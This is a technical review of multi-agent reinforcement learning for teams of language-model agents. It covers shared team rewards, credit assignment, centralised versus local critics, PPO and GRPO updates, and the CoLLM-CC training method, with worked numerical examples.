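# Centralised critics and shared value signals in training teams of language-model agents

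## How a team of language models is trained from a shared reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. Researchers have recently applied this method to language models. They have two or more models work on the same task, score their joint output, and use the score to adjust each model. An agent is one language model, or one role that a shared model plays, that writes its own messages within the team. The tasks include writing programs, answering questions with a search engine, and debating a problem until the agents settle on an answer.

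Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of two agents to write code. Both agents start as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open code model with three billion parameters, and both get the same programming problem. One writes a helper function named `aux`. The other writes the main function, which can call `aux`, without seeing the helper's code. A program then combines the two functions and runs unit tests, which compare the output for a given input with the correct answer. The team earns points in stages, first for defining both functions, then for valid Python, then for the share of tests that pass, and finally a bonus if the main function calls the helper. Failing a stage ends the scoring. Both agents receive the same total as a team reward.

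Such a total is a single number, so it can be hard to tell from it which agent did the work. One problem, `compare_one`, asks for the larger of two values in its original type, or `None` if they are equal. In a solution that Liu and colleagues print, the helper converts its first input from text to a number but not its second, so it crashes when the second is text. The main function calls the helper inside a `try` block and falls back on its own solution if the helper crashes, so any credit on those inputs belongs to the main function. When the inputs are two equal numbers, however, the helper wrongly returns the number instead of `None`. This doesn't cause a crash, so the fallback never runs and the program fails because of the helper.

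### From a score to a change in the model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every response it could write. That distribution is its policy, $\pi(a \mid h)$, where $h$ is what the agent has read and written so far and $a$ is the response. Policy-gradient methods sample a response, add up the reward that follows (the return, $G$), and shift the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the response more likely in proportion to $G$:

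$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the main agent had two possible responses, calling the helper (probability 0.2) or ignoring it, and a single parameter that set the log-odds between them. The gradient for calling is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and a return of 1, the log-odds rise by 0.08 and the probability goes from 0.200 to 0.213. The same rule, known as REINFORCE, applies to a real model with billions of parameters.

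Under this rule, if every program earns at least a few points, every sampled response becomes more likely, including the poor ones. The remedy is to multiply by $G - b$ instead of $G$, where the baseline $b$ is the reward expected beforehand. With a baseline of 0.5, a return of 1 moves the probability of calling the helper from 0.200 to 0.206, and a return of 0 moves it down to 0.194. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) explains that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the response. In the toy case, the gradient that $b$ multiplies is +0.8 for calling, which happens 20% of the time, and −0.2 for ignoring, which happens 80% of the time. These values average to zero, so subtracting the baseline does not change the average update. A good baseline does reduce the variance, the scatter of individual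 updates around that average.

How far a response beats expectations is its advantage:

$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

$V(h)$ is the expected return before the agent responds, and $Q(h,a)$ is the expected return after it gives response $a$. If programs for this problem pass 50% of their tests on average, and programs containing this particular main function pass 80%, the advantage $Q(h,a) - V(h)$ is +0.3. Developers don't know these expectations exactly, so they train a second model, called a critic or value function, to predict them, and discard it after training.

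A critic becomes most useful when a task has several turns. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, gave a helper-and-main team two attempts at each problem, with error reports from a syntax checker or a test run in between. The critic can judge the first attempt without waiting for the second, through the temporal-difference (TD) error:

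$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

The reward at turn $t$ is $r_t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, set to 1 here. Suppose the critic expects 1.0 points over the two turns. The first attempt earns 0.5, and after the error report the critic expects 0.7 more, so the TD error is $\delta$ = 0.5 + 0.7 − 1.0 = +0.2. The second attempt earns 0.6, so $\delta$ = 0.6 + 0 − 0.7 = −0.1. The two errors sum to +0.1, the amount by which the total reward of 1.1 exceeded the original forecast. The first turn went better than the critic expected, and the second went slightly worse. The critic learns by reducing $\delta^2$, and the agents use $\delta$ as an estimate of the advantage.

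Sampling from large models is expensive, so trainers often make several updates from one batch of responses. By the later updates the model has drifted from the version that wrote them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the damage. It takes the ratio $\rho$ of a response's new probability to its old one and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

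If $\epsilon$ = 0.2, the advantage is +0.5 and the response's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, then $\rho$ is 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. The minimum is 0.60 and stays there if the probability rises further, so the response contributes no more gradient until the trainer collects a new batch.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps most of this machinery but does without the critic. It samples several responses to the same task and lets the group's average serve as the baseline:

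$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Four responses that score 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their scores. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) gives the full objective, which combines this advantage with PPO's clipped ratio and adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Training a team involves sampling whole team runs, called rollouts, instead of single responses. *Dr. MAS* (2026) computes each run's advantage from its final reward and assigns it to every output of every agent in the run.

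### One number, two authors

That last step is difficult with teams because every agent gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. Suppose one run of the coding team earns a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.5. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage is +0.5 for both agents. If the helper was an empty function and the main function solved the problem alone, the trainer still pushes the helper's model towards writing empty functions, as strongly as it pushes the main agent's model towards a working solution. A shared reward can also penalise good work. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes a box-pushing game in which a tool agent worked out a valid path for the box, but the planning agent, before training, misread it. Under a purely shared score, the tool agent's correct message would be penalised as much as the misreading.

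The shared reward is still right on average, but the averaging takes many runs. An empty helper also turns up in failed runs, where it gets −0.5, and if it has no effect on the outcome, the positive and negative updates cancel. Suppose the helper writes something useful half the time, and the team succeeds in 70% of those runs and 30% of the rest. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the baseline is 0.5. Useful helpers then get an average advantage of +0.2, but each run gives either +0.5 or −0.5, depending largely on what the main agent did. It takes about twenty runs with a useful helper before the average is two standard errors above zero. More teammates or more turns add noise, so the averaging takes longer. Working out how much of the outcome each agent or message deserves is called credit assignment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through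 Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) uses the term "credit diffusion" for what happens when every agent gets an equal share.

Averaging also cannot help an agent whose work no longer matters. Once the main function solves every problem unaided, nothing the helper writes changes the score, so the helper's expected update is zero. The helper has become a lazy agent, one that collects the reward for its teammate's work. The bonus for calling the helper is only a weak guard against this. The `compare_one` solution, for example, meets the condition for the bonus by calling its faulty helper inside the `try` block.

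### The formal setting

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The definition that Liu and colleagues adapted to language models has these parts:

- a set of $n$ agents, two in the coding team;
- a state $s_t$, which covers the condition of the user and of any outside tools at turn $t$, and which no agent sees directly;
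- an observation $o_{i,t}$ for each agent $i$, namely its prompt;
- an action $a_{i,t}$ for each agent, namely its complete response, with $\mathbf{a}_t$ for all the responses together;
- a reward function that turns the state and the joint action into one number for the whole team;
- a transition rule that gives the next state, for instance after the tests have run;
- a horizon $H$, the maximum number of turns.

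An agent's local history, $h_{i,t}$, is everything it has read and written up to turn $t$. The joint history, $\mathbf{h}_t$, is the collection of all agents' local histories. Each agent's policy depends only on its local history, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. The goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward over the horizon. Finding the optimum is intractable in general because the problem is NEXP-complete, which Amato glosses as "essentially doubly exponential". Practical methods instead improve the policies step by step.

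In the standard model all agents act at once, but in many language-model teams they take turns. In the search team in *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems* (2025), for example, a rewriter turns the question into search queries, a reranker selects among the results and an answerer writes the reply. *Dr. MAS* handles turn-taking by recording which agent is active at each step.

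A single team reward makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed, but personal rewards can lead agents to choose actions that lower the team's total. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which two agents each choose between two actions. The team earns 10 if both choose the first action, 7 if they choose differently and 0 if both choose the second. Suppose this payoff is divided into personal rewards. Each agent gets 5 when both choose the first action, and when they differ, the agent that chose the second action gets 6 and its partner gets 1. If one agent chooses the first action, the other does better with the second (6 against 5), so the pair settles on a total of 7. A different division of the same totals would have kept them at 10. A designer who writes personal rewards has to get the division right for every situation, which becomes harder with more agents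 and longer tasks. A team reward avoids this problem, but the designer must then find another way to separate the agents' contributions.

### Why the action is a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training can treat either each token or each whole response as an action. If tokens are the actions, the agent picks from a vocabulary of manageable size, but a two-turn coding task becomes a sequence of hundreds of decisions with hardly any reward along the way, because half a function has no test score. If responses are the actions, the same task has a horizon of 2 and every action has a measurable consequence, but the set of possible actions is enormous. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a limit of 200 tokens per response allow about $10^{1035}$ responses. Most work on teams still treats responses as actions, although Liu and colleagues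 call the best way to model the problem an open question.

A policy gradient needs the probability of only the response that the agent actually gave. The model produces it as a product over tokens:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{\mu} \pi(a_\mu \mid h, a_{<\mu})$$

The probability of a response is found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give a response probability of 0.36, or a log-probability of −1.02. The trainer can get these figures without generating the text again, by feeding the finished response back into the model and reading off the probability of every token at once. Liu and colleagues use this method, called a teacher-forced pass, in their actor-critic work.

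Implementations differ in how they handle the token probabilities within a response. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the probability of the whole response grows by a factor of 7.3, far outside PPO's usual clipping limits. The GRPO objective in *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* therefore clips the probability ratio of each token separately, while giving every token in a response the same advantage. *DecArena* (2026), which trains decentralised teams on groups of eight complete runs, uses the mean log-probability of the tokens instead of the sum, so a long message does not outweigh a short one merely because of its length.

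### Training with more information than the agents will have

During training, the developer can see everything, including both functions, the test results and the prompts. At deployment, each agent has only its local history. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) covers any method that uses information from all agents to train policies that later run on local information. The best-known example is a centralised critic, which predicts the team's return from the joint history. Only the trainer uses the critic, so the agents never need its inputs. Part of its appeal is that it may help with non-stationarity, the problem that what each agent should learn changes while its teammates learn. For example, when the main agent starts to write its own backup solutions, the same helper code contributes less to the team's return than before, though nothing in the helper's own history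 has changed. A critic that takes both histories as input at least has information about the cause.

The idea is older than language models. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces it through research on planning back to the economics of team decisions in the 1950s. In reinforcement learning, two methods made centralised critics popular. MADDPG, from 2017, gave each agent a critic that saw everyone's observations and actions, and it also covered agents that compete. COMA, from 2018, added a counterfactual baseline. For each agent, it subtracts the team's expected value if that agent redrew its action from its policy while the others' actions stayed the same. If the main function passes every test whatever the helper writes, the helper's baseline is 1 and its advantage is 0, whereas the plain shared reward gave it +0.5. COMA averages over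 every action the agent could have taken, so it works in a video game with a dozen moves but can't be computed over $10^{1035}$ responses. MAPPO (2022) dropped the counterfactual, combined PPO with a centralised critic and became the standard method. Independent PPO, which uses only local critics, typically did about as well on the usual benchmarks, which is some reason for caution about how much the central information adds.

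### Four things called "centralised" or "shared"

The literature on language-model teams applies these two words to several different things, and a paper may use any combination of them.

| What the agents have in common | In the coding team | Present at deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Both agents get the same test score | No |
| Critic on the joint history | One critic reads both agents' prompts and code | No |
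| Per-agent critic on a common transcript | Each agent has a critic, and both critics read messages that everyone can see | The critics go, the transcript stays |
| Model weights | One model plays both roles under different prompts | Yes |

Training can be called centralised even without a centralised critic. Independent PPO agents usually share one set of weights but estimate advantages from local histories, and Amato classes the method as centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) because of the shared weights. Liu and colleagues describe the advantage in MAGRPO, their group-relative method, as centralised because it compares the returns of whole teams, although it involves no critic. A centralised critic estimates how well separate policies do when each acts on its own history, so it does not imply a central controller.

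How much a joint-history critic differs from a transcript critic depends on the task. In an open debate, where every agent reads every message, the agents' local histories are nearly the same, and a critic given only the transcript misses just the private prompts and hidden reasoning. The two designs differ sharply for the two coders, who have no common transcript.

### Where the approaches part

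Researchers have tried four ways of turning the team's score into a signal for each agent. Some train a centralised critic on the joint history. Liu and colleagues do this in CoLLM-CC and argue that the extra information helps enough on long tasks with rare rewards to justify the critic. Others attach value functions to the shared transcript in debates and pipelines, where the agents already read a common record. Group-relative methods such as MAGRPO avoid training a critic but rely on comparing enough sampled team runs. The fourth approach measures contributions directly, by changing or removing a message and observing how the outcome changes. This is still rare at the level of single messages. In a hand-curated pool of 84 works that Zhang had collected by May 2026, only one explicitly estimated the counterfactual value of an individual message.

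These approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether a critic that predicts the team's reward also learns which message helped, or only which tasks are easy. The second is what goes wrong when several models learn at once from one score, and which kind of signal prevents it. The third is whether the trained team does better than a single model given the same training.

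## What the theory of centralised critics promises, and what it assumes

In early work on centralised critics, including MADDPG, researchers expected a critic that reads every agent's history to help agents cooperate and to make training steadier. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao et al., 2021) checks both expectations by comparing one joint critic with a set of local critics, one per agent. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero et al., 2024) extends the analysis to critics that read the true state of the environment. The proofs in these papers show that a joint critic does not by itself improve cooperation and can make the agents' updates noisier. However, they assume that the critics have finished learning, and in practice critics never quite finish.

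### The same update on average

A critic has converged when it predicts exactly the average return under the agents' current policies. The joint critic then has a value $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ for every combination of histories and responses, while agent $i$'s local critic has a value $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ for that agent's history and response alone. The local value is an average of the joint ones:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}\mid h_i,a_i}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\big]$$

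Suppose the helper in the coding team gets the same prompt and writes the same code in two runs. In one run, the main agent has a clear error report, and the joint critic predicts a return of 0.9. In the other, the report is missing, and the joint critic predicts 0.3. The local critic receives the same input in both runs, so it learns to predict the average, 0.6, if the two cases are equally common.

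The policy gradient multiplies the critic's value by $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, which is the same in both runs because it depends only on the helper's own history and response. Over many runs, the joint critic's value is 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half, which averages to 0.6, the value the local critic gives every time. This averaging is called marginalising over the teammates' histories and actions. The expected gradient is the same whether the averaging happens while a local critic learns its values or across the agent's updates with a joint critic.

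It follows that a joint critic cannot lead agents out of a failure of cooperation that traps them under local critics. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and share the payoff:

| | Agent 1: first | Agent 1: second | Agent 1: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: second | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: third | 0 | 0 | 5 |

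If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's first action has an average payoff of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 and its third has an average payoff of (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.7. The joint critic has the correct value of 11 for the best pair of actions, but agent 1 chooses only one action in that pair, and its average update favours the third action. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, both teams settled on the third action and a payoff of 5. A single controller that chose both actions found the best pair, with a payoff of 11.

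The same thing happened in Move Box, a task where two agents must together push a heavy box to a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100. Teams with either kind of history-based critic chose the near target. The far target gives its reward only if both agents go for it, and neither did so often enough for the other to learn to. Researchers call this a shadowed equilibrium. On the positive side, a joint critic will not steer agents towards a plan that requires shared information they don't have.

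### When centralising adds noise and when it removes it

Two critics with the same average can still produce very different individual updates. The second theorem proves that the joint critic's gradient has at least as much variance as the local critic's. Leaving out a constant for discounting, the excess is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big)\,\big\lVert\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

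The variance inside the brackets measures how much the joint value varies while agent $i$'s own history and response stay fixed. Some of that variation comes from what teammates do. In the Morning Game, one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other pairs earn nothing. If both choose at random, the local critic always values cereal at 1.5, while the joint critic values it at 3 with milk and 0 with vodka.

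The rest comes from what teammates have seen. In the Guess Game, each agent sees a random bit and tries to match the bit the other agent saw. The team gets 10 if both succeed, −10 if both fail and 0 otherwise. No policy can beat an average of 0, and the local critic always predicts 0. The joint critic sees both bits, so it predicts 10 and −10 a quarter of the time each and 0 otherwise, and its predictions have a variance of 50. None of this variation helps an agent choose better. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved that the excess variance grows linearly with the number of agents and with the square of their local advantages.

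All of this applies to a critic whose action value replaces the return in the update. Trainers can instead subtract the critic's prediction from a sampled return, which can reverse the comparison. Suppose agent 1 always has the same history, and its teammate has a history that agent 1 can't see, which is good or bad with equal chance. The team's return is 1 if the teammate's history is good and 0 if it is bad, whatever agent 1 does.

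| What multiplies agent 1's gradient | Joint critic | Local critic |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's action value | 1 or 0 | always 0.5 |
| The sampled return minus the critic's baseline | always 0 | +0.5 or −0.5 |

Agent 1's response makes no difference in this example, so the ideal update is zero. Suppose it chooses between two responses with equal probability, and the gradient is +0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. If the trainer uses the critic's prediction as an action value, the update has a variance of 0.125 with the joint critic and 0.0625 with the local one. The joint critic's update is then as noisy as one that uses the raw return with no critic. If the trainer instead subtracts the prediction from the return as a baseline, the variance is 0 with the joint critic and still 0.0625 with the local one. Centralising can therefore add or remove noise, depending on how the trainer uses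 the critic's prediction.

A joint baseline can account only for what is already in the histories. The Morning Game has no histories, so both critics' baselines are 1, the average payoff, and choosing cereal still gives +2 with milk and −1 with vodka. For the two coders, a joint baseline has little to add on the first attempt, when both prompts describe the same problem and neither agent has written anything. On the second attempt, it can account for both first drafts. The TD error that Liu and colleagues use includes the critic's forecast for the next turn, which stands in for later returns, and its forecast for the current turn, which serves as a baseline. Over several turns, a joint critic can therefore add noise through the next-turn forecast and remove it through the current-turn forecast.

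### Critics that read the true state

During training in a simulator, the developer often knows the true state, which is usually shorter than the agents' histories and free of errors. COMA and MADDPG popularised giving the critic this state instead of the histories. Lyu and colleagues proved that such a critic can be biased, meaning that its updates are wrong even on average. Two different histories can imply the same probabilities for the state but lead the agents to act differently afterwards. The histories then have different true values, but the state critic's average value is the same for both.

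Their example is Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. An agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. For a team that listens twice and then opens the more promising door, the state critic values a round of listening at −18.175 wherever the tiger is, because it averages over all the histories the agents might have. But if both agents have already heard the tiger on the left twice, they will open the right-hand door next, which is worth 19.93 on average. The critic's estimate doesn't reflect what the agents have learned. As Amato points out, listening won't raise the value such a critic assigns, so agents trained with it have no reason to gather information.

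Giving the critic both the state and the joint history removes the bias. In theory, this critic has the highest variance of the unbiased critics, and a local critic has the lowest. Lyu and colleagues still recommend using both the state and the joint history as the default for an unfamiliar task, because such a critic is often easier to learn. For the coding team, the state might include hidden test results. The centralised critic that Liu and colleagues built for language models can take extra information of this kind, such as progress through the task. It avoids the bias because it adds this information to the joint history instead of replacing the history.

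### What the experiments found

On most of the benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues tried, including StarCraft battles and pursuit games, joint and local history critics performed about equally well. Where they differed, the local critics usually did better. In Dec-Tiger, teams with a joint critic learned to open an agreed door on the first step without listening. This avoids the penalty of 100 for opening different doors but earns −15 on average. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, the joint critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. A larger grid gives teammates more possible histories, and variation in teammates' histories is also the source of noise in the Guess Game.

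The results for state critics did not fit the theory neatly. In the 2024 experiments, they did best in most of the StarCraft scenarios, where little that matters is hidden, because agents see nearby units and distant ones are rarely relevant. In Move Box, a state critic even led the team to the far target, apparently because its bias happened to push the agents out of the trap. The critic with both state and history was clearly best in Predator and Prey. These experiments used small networks trained from scratch, and they support choosing a critic to suit the task more than any one design.

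### Why practice still favours centralised critics

The theorems compare critics that have converged, but a critic has to learn while the agents are changing. Suppose the second agent in the Morning Game goes from choosing milk 50% of the time to 90%. The correct local value of cereal rises from 1.5 to 2.7, so a local critic that had just learned 1.5 is now wrong. The joint values of cereal are still 3 with milk and 0 without it. In longer tasks the joint values also shift, because they depend on what the agents will do in later turns, but the joint critic doesn't have to infer what teammates have seen and done so far.

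This is why the assumption of convergence tends to fail for local critics first. Liu and colleagues make the same argument for language models, and their local critics struggled to converge on long tasks with rare rewards. Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off between bias and variance, in which a joint critic's predictions should in practice be less biased but its updates are noisier. They expect a joint critic to work best with a moderate number of agents, since both its input and its noise grow with the team. The coding team has two agents and the search team three, so in terms of size, language-model teams are good candidates for a joint critic.

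### Small action sets, and methods that need them

The classical results come from matrix games, grid worlds and video games, where an agent picks from a short list of actions. The proofs about critics don't depend on the length of that list, but another large family of CTDE methods does. Value factorisation trains one network per agent, and each network gives a score to every available action. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the trainer adds up the scores of the actions that the agents took and fits the sum to the team's return:

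$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\approx\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

At deployment, each agent picks its own highest-scoring action. If VDN trains on all four pairs in the Morning Game equally often, the best fit gives 2 for cereal with milk, 0 for pickles with vodka and 1 for each mismatch. Most of these values are wrong, but both agents still make the right choice. In the Climb Game, the same procedure leads both agents to choose the third action.

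QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's score rises. This allows more complicated combinations while ensuring that the agents' separate best choices together make the best joint choice according to the learned function. Amato notes that QMIX should fail when an agent's best action depends on what a teammate is doing at the same moment, just as the best food to serve depends on the drink.

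Both methods need the highest score over all actions, in both training and deployment, so they fail for the same reason as COMA's baseline when an action is a whole response. Exploration is also harder than for classical agents, which often explore by occasionally taking a random action. *QLASS* (2025), which trains a value model to guide a language agent's search, points out that random text rarely earns any reward. A critic that predicts $V(\mathbf{h})$ doesn't need a list of actions, because its only input is the history.

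Factorisation can still work where a team has only a few discrete choices. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, used QMIX to decide which agents communicate. In each round, an agent picks one of six actions, such as working alone, broadcasting to everyone or querying one teammate, and the language models then write the messages. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as the underlying model, the system scored 20.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, against 19.2% for each of the two best competing frameworks. The training assigns credit only for the choice of whom to talk to, not for the wording of messages.

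### Compact observations and hidden teammates

A classical agent might observe its own position and a few nearby objects at each step, and a small recurrent network can summarise these observations. A coding agent's history may contain a long prompt, several drafts and an error log. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) identifies this as a difficulty for both agents and critics, which must work out the state of the task and what teammates know from long stretches of text. A joint critic has the most to read, but language-model critics usually start from a model that already understands text, which gives them an advantage over the small networks in the classical experiments.

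The theorems apply directly to teams with private histories, such as the two coders. When agents take turns writing on a transcript that everyone reads, the local and joint critics have practically the same correct values, so their updates match in variance as well as on average. A critic given only the true state could still be biased, because the transcript may not show, for example, whether a hidden test will pass.

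Work on preference learning suggests that a mismatch of information can seriously hurt performance when agents cannot see their teammates. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), agents learn from preferences supplied by a comparator. Decentralised agents did poorly in most domains when the comparator was centralised, partly because it had information that they lacked. This is a harder case than a joint critic, because a comparator's preferences can favour behaviour that the agents cannot produce, whereas a critic on the joint history only estimates how well their existing policies do.

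### Starting from nothing, and starting again

The Climb Game goes wrong because both agents begin by choosing at random. If each agent instead picks the first action with probability $p$ and divides the rest equally between the other two, the first action is worth $26p-15$ to agent 1 and the third is worth $5.5(1-p)$. The first is therefore better for agent 1 once $p$ exceeds about 0.65, and the threshold for agent 2 is slightly lower. Above both thresholds, either kind of critic leads the pair to the payoff of 11. Language models start a task with habits from earlier training, such as what a helper function normally does, and these may put a team above the thresholds from the start. Habits can also put a team below them. A team that begins with a firm but mediocre habit may rarely try the better one, and a joint critic would help it no more than a local critic.

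Classical methods also tend to assume that returning to an earlier state is hard. A robot can't easily put a room back to how it was a minute ago, so it needs a critic that can estimate the value of a situation it may meet only once. A conversation is much easier to restore, because the trainer can feed the saved transcript back to the agents and sample what they write next. The average return over several such continuations estimates the same quantity a critic predicts, without requiring a converged critic, but the agents have to generate more text. If the agents have also edited files, the trainer has to undo those edits, and it can't recall messages they have already sent to a user.

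## The case for a critic that reads every agent's history

Sampling several continuations from every point in a conversation soon takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues base their case for centralised critics on this problem in their actor-critic paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They consider teams whose agents write in parallel and exchange few or no messages. These agents need a signal with little noise over several turns, and a critic that reads the joint history can provide one from a single run of the team. Liu and colleagues make the same claims in the ICML abstract as in the earlier preprint.

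### Why parallel agents need a steady signal

Most teams of language models follow a fixed procedure. In a pipeline, each agent waits for the previous one to finish, and in a debate, the agents read and answer one another over several rounds. Agents that work in parallel don't have to wait for each other and can run on separate machines. Each reads only its own part of the task, so small models may be enough. When Liu and colleagues had two small models summarise Reddit posts, a trained parallel team took 1.8 seconds and an untrained pipeline took 4.3. The speed advantage depends on the task, however. On coding problems, the untrained pipeline and a parallel team trained with a centralised critic both took 2.6 seconds.

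However, parallel agents can't clear up misunderstandings while they write. The main coder writes its first attempt without seeing the helper's code, so it has to learn during training which mistakes the helper tends to make and how to guard against them. The total reward is a noisy signal for learning this because it depends on everything both agents write in the remaining turns.

The TD error removes much of that noise. Suppose a task has four turns, and chance in each turn independently adds a variance of 1 to the total reward. If the trainer judges the first response by the whole return minus a baseline, the signal has a variance of 4. The TD error for the first turn contains only that turn's reward and the change in the critic's forecast, so with a perfect critic its variance is 1. Real critics make mistakes that can push the update in the wrong direction, so the fourfold reduction is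 a best case.

Subtracting the critic's forecast from the actual outcome gives an advantage estimate, which can be less noisy still if the critic reads every agent's history. For agents that must work with teammates the trainer doesn't control, *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) proves that advantage estimates using those teammates' histories are still correct on average and, under certain conditions, have strictly lower variance than estimates that leave them out. In experiments, critics that read the teammates' histories did as well as or better than critics that didn't. The agents were not language models, but the proof supports using a critic in the same way for agents that are.

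### What it costs to sample instead

A trainer can also reduce noise by averaging over more samples. In MAGRPO, the critic-free method that Liu and colleagues introduced earlier, the team writes $K$ joint responses at each turn, and their average return is the baseline. Each joint response leads to a different history, and the team must write $K$ more from each history at the next turn, so the runs form a tree that branches $K$ ways at every turn.

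With $n$ agents, the first turn takes $nK$ calls to a language model. The second turn starts from $K$ histories and takes $nK^2$ calls, and so on up to the horizon $H$:

$$N = nK + nK^2 + \dots + nK^H = \frac{nK(K^H-1)}{K-1}$$

Two agents with $K$ = 4 need 8 + 32 = 40 calls for two turns and 8 + 32 + 128 + 512 = 680 calls for four. A method with a critic can learn from one rollout, which takes $nH$ calls.

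| Two agents | Calls for the full tree | Calls for one rollout |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ = 4, two turns | 40 | 4 |
| $K$ = 2, four turns | 60 | 8 |
| $K$ = 4, four turns | 680 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues never ran the 680-call case. They reduced $K$ to 2 for their four-turn tasks because the tree grew so quickly.

A bigger tree does provide more data about each problem. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient at turn $t$, counting from 0, falls by a factor of $K^{H-t}$, which is 256 for the first turn of the largest tree in the table. Their proof assumes that gradient estimates from different branches are independent, but they concede in a footnote that this is usually hard to satisfy because dialogues that begin the same way tend to have similar values. The actual reduction can be much smaller. With $K$ = 4, the tree contains only four different first responses, however many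 continuations follow, so the noise from sampling those responses falls only by a factor of 4.

The formula also applies only to sampling a full tree. A trainer can instead run the team $K$ times without branching, which takes $nKH$ calls, or 32 for two agents, four runs and four turns. With groups of eight complete runs, as in *DecArena*, a team and task of that size would take 64. The baseline is worse in later turns, because by then the runs have different histories and their average mixes easy situations with hard ones. But the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of turns instead of exponentially. The number of calls is therefore a strong argument against full trees but a much weaker one against training without a critic.

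### How CoLLM-CC trains a team

With CoLLM-CC, Liu and colleagues train a team on a two-turn coding problem as follows:

1. The trainer draws a problem and sends each agent its own prompt. The agents are separate models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for the helper and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for the main function.
2. Each agent writes a response using only its local history, and the trainer records the probability of that response.
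3. A program scores the combined code and sends the agents new prompts with feedback, for example that four of five tests passed and that the failed test expected 2 but got 1.
4. The agents make a second attempt, unless the first passed every test and made proper use of the helper.
5. The trainer computes the TD error for each turn from the critic's forecasts on the joint history, and uses it to update the critic and both agents.

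The critic is a language model with a value head, a small added layer that outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. For coding, it is another Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the same size as the helper. In one Minecraft task, each response can run to 512 tokens, so by the fourth turn the critic may have to read 3,072 tokens of earlier responses in addition to the prompts.

The critic also receives global information, written $m_t$. In these experiments, $m_t$ is two short sentences giving the turn number, the total number of turns, the last reward and the maximum possible reward. The team earns a reward every turn, so a history from the first turn has more reward ahead of it than an equally good history from the last turn. Knowing the turn number lets the critic account for this in its forecast.

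The update for agent $i$ follows the direction

$$\rho_{i,t}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})$$

where $\delta_t$ is the TD error and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the same probability ratio as in PPO. CoLLM-CC resembles MAPPO in having a centralised critic, but this update lacks PPO's clipping of the ratio. In CoMLRL's *multi agent actor critic*, the documentation for the team's code library, the version with separate critics drops the ratio as well.

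All agents share the same error $\delta_t$ within a turn, as they would share a plain team reward, so CoLLM-CC divides credit between turns but not between agents. The joint history still helps indirectly. If the helper's first draft was poor, a critic that reads it predicts a lower return for the second turn, so the main agent's second response is penalised less for a problem that was already there.

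### Separate critics for comparison

CoLLM-DC collects its data in the same way but gives each agent its own critic, which reads only that agent's local history. Each agent therefore has its own forecast and TD error, though every TD error still uses the team's reward.

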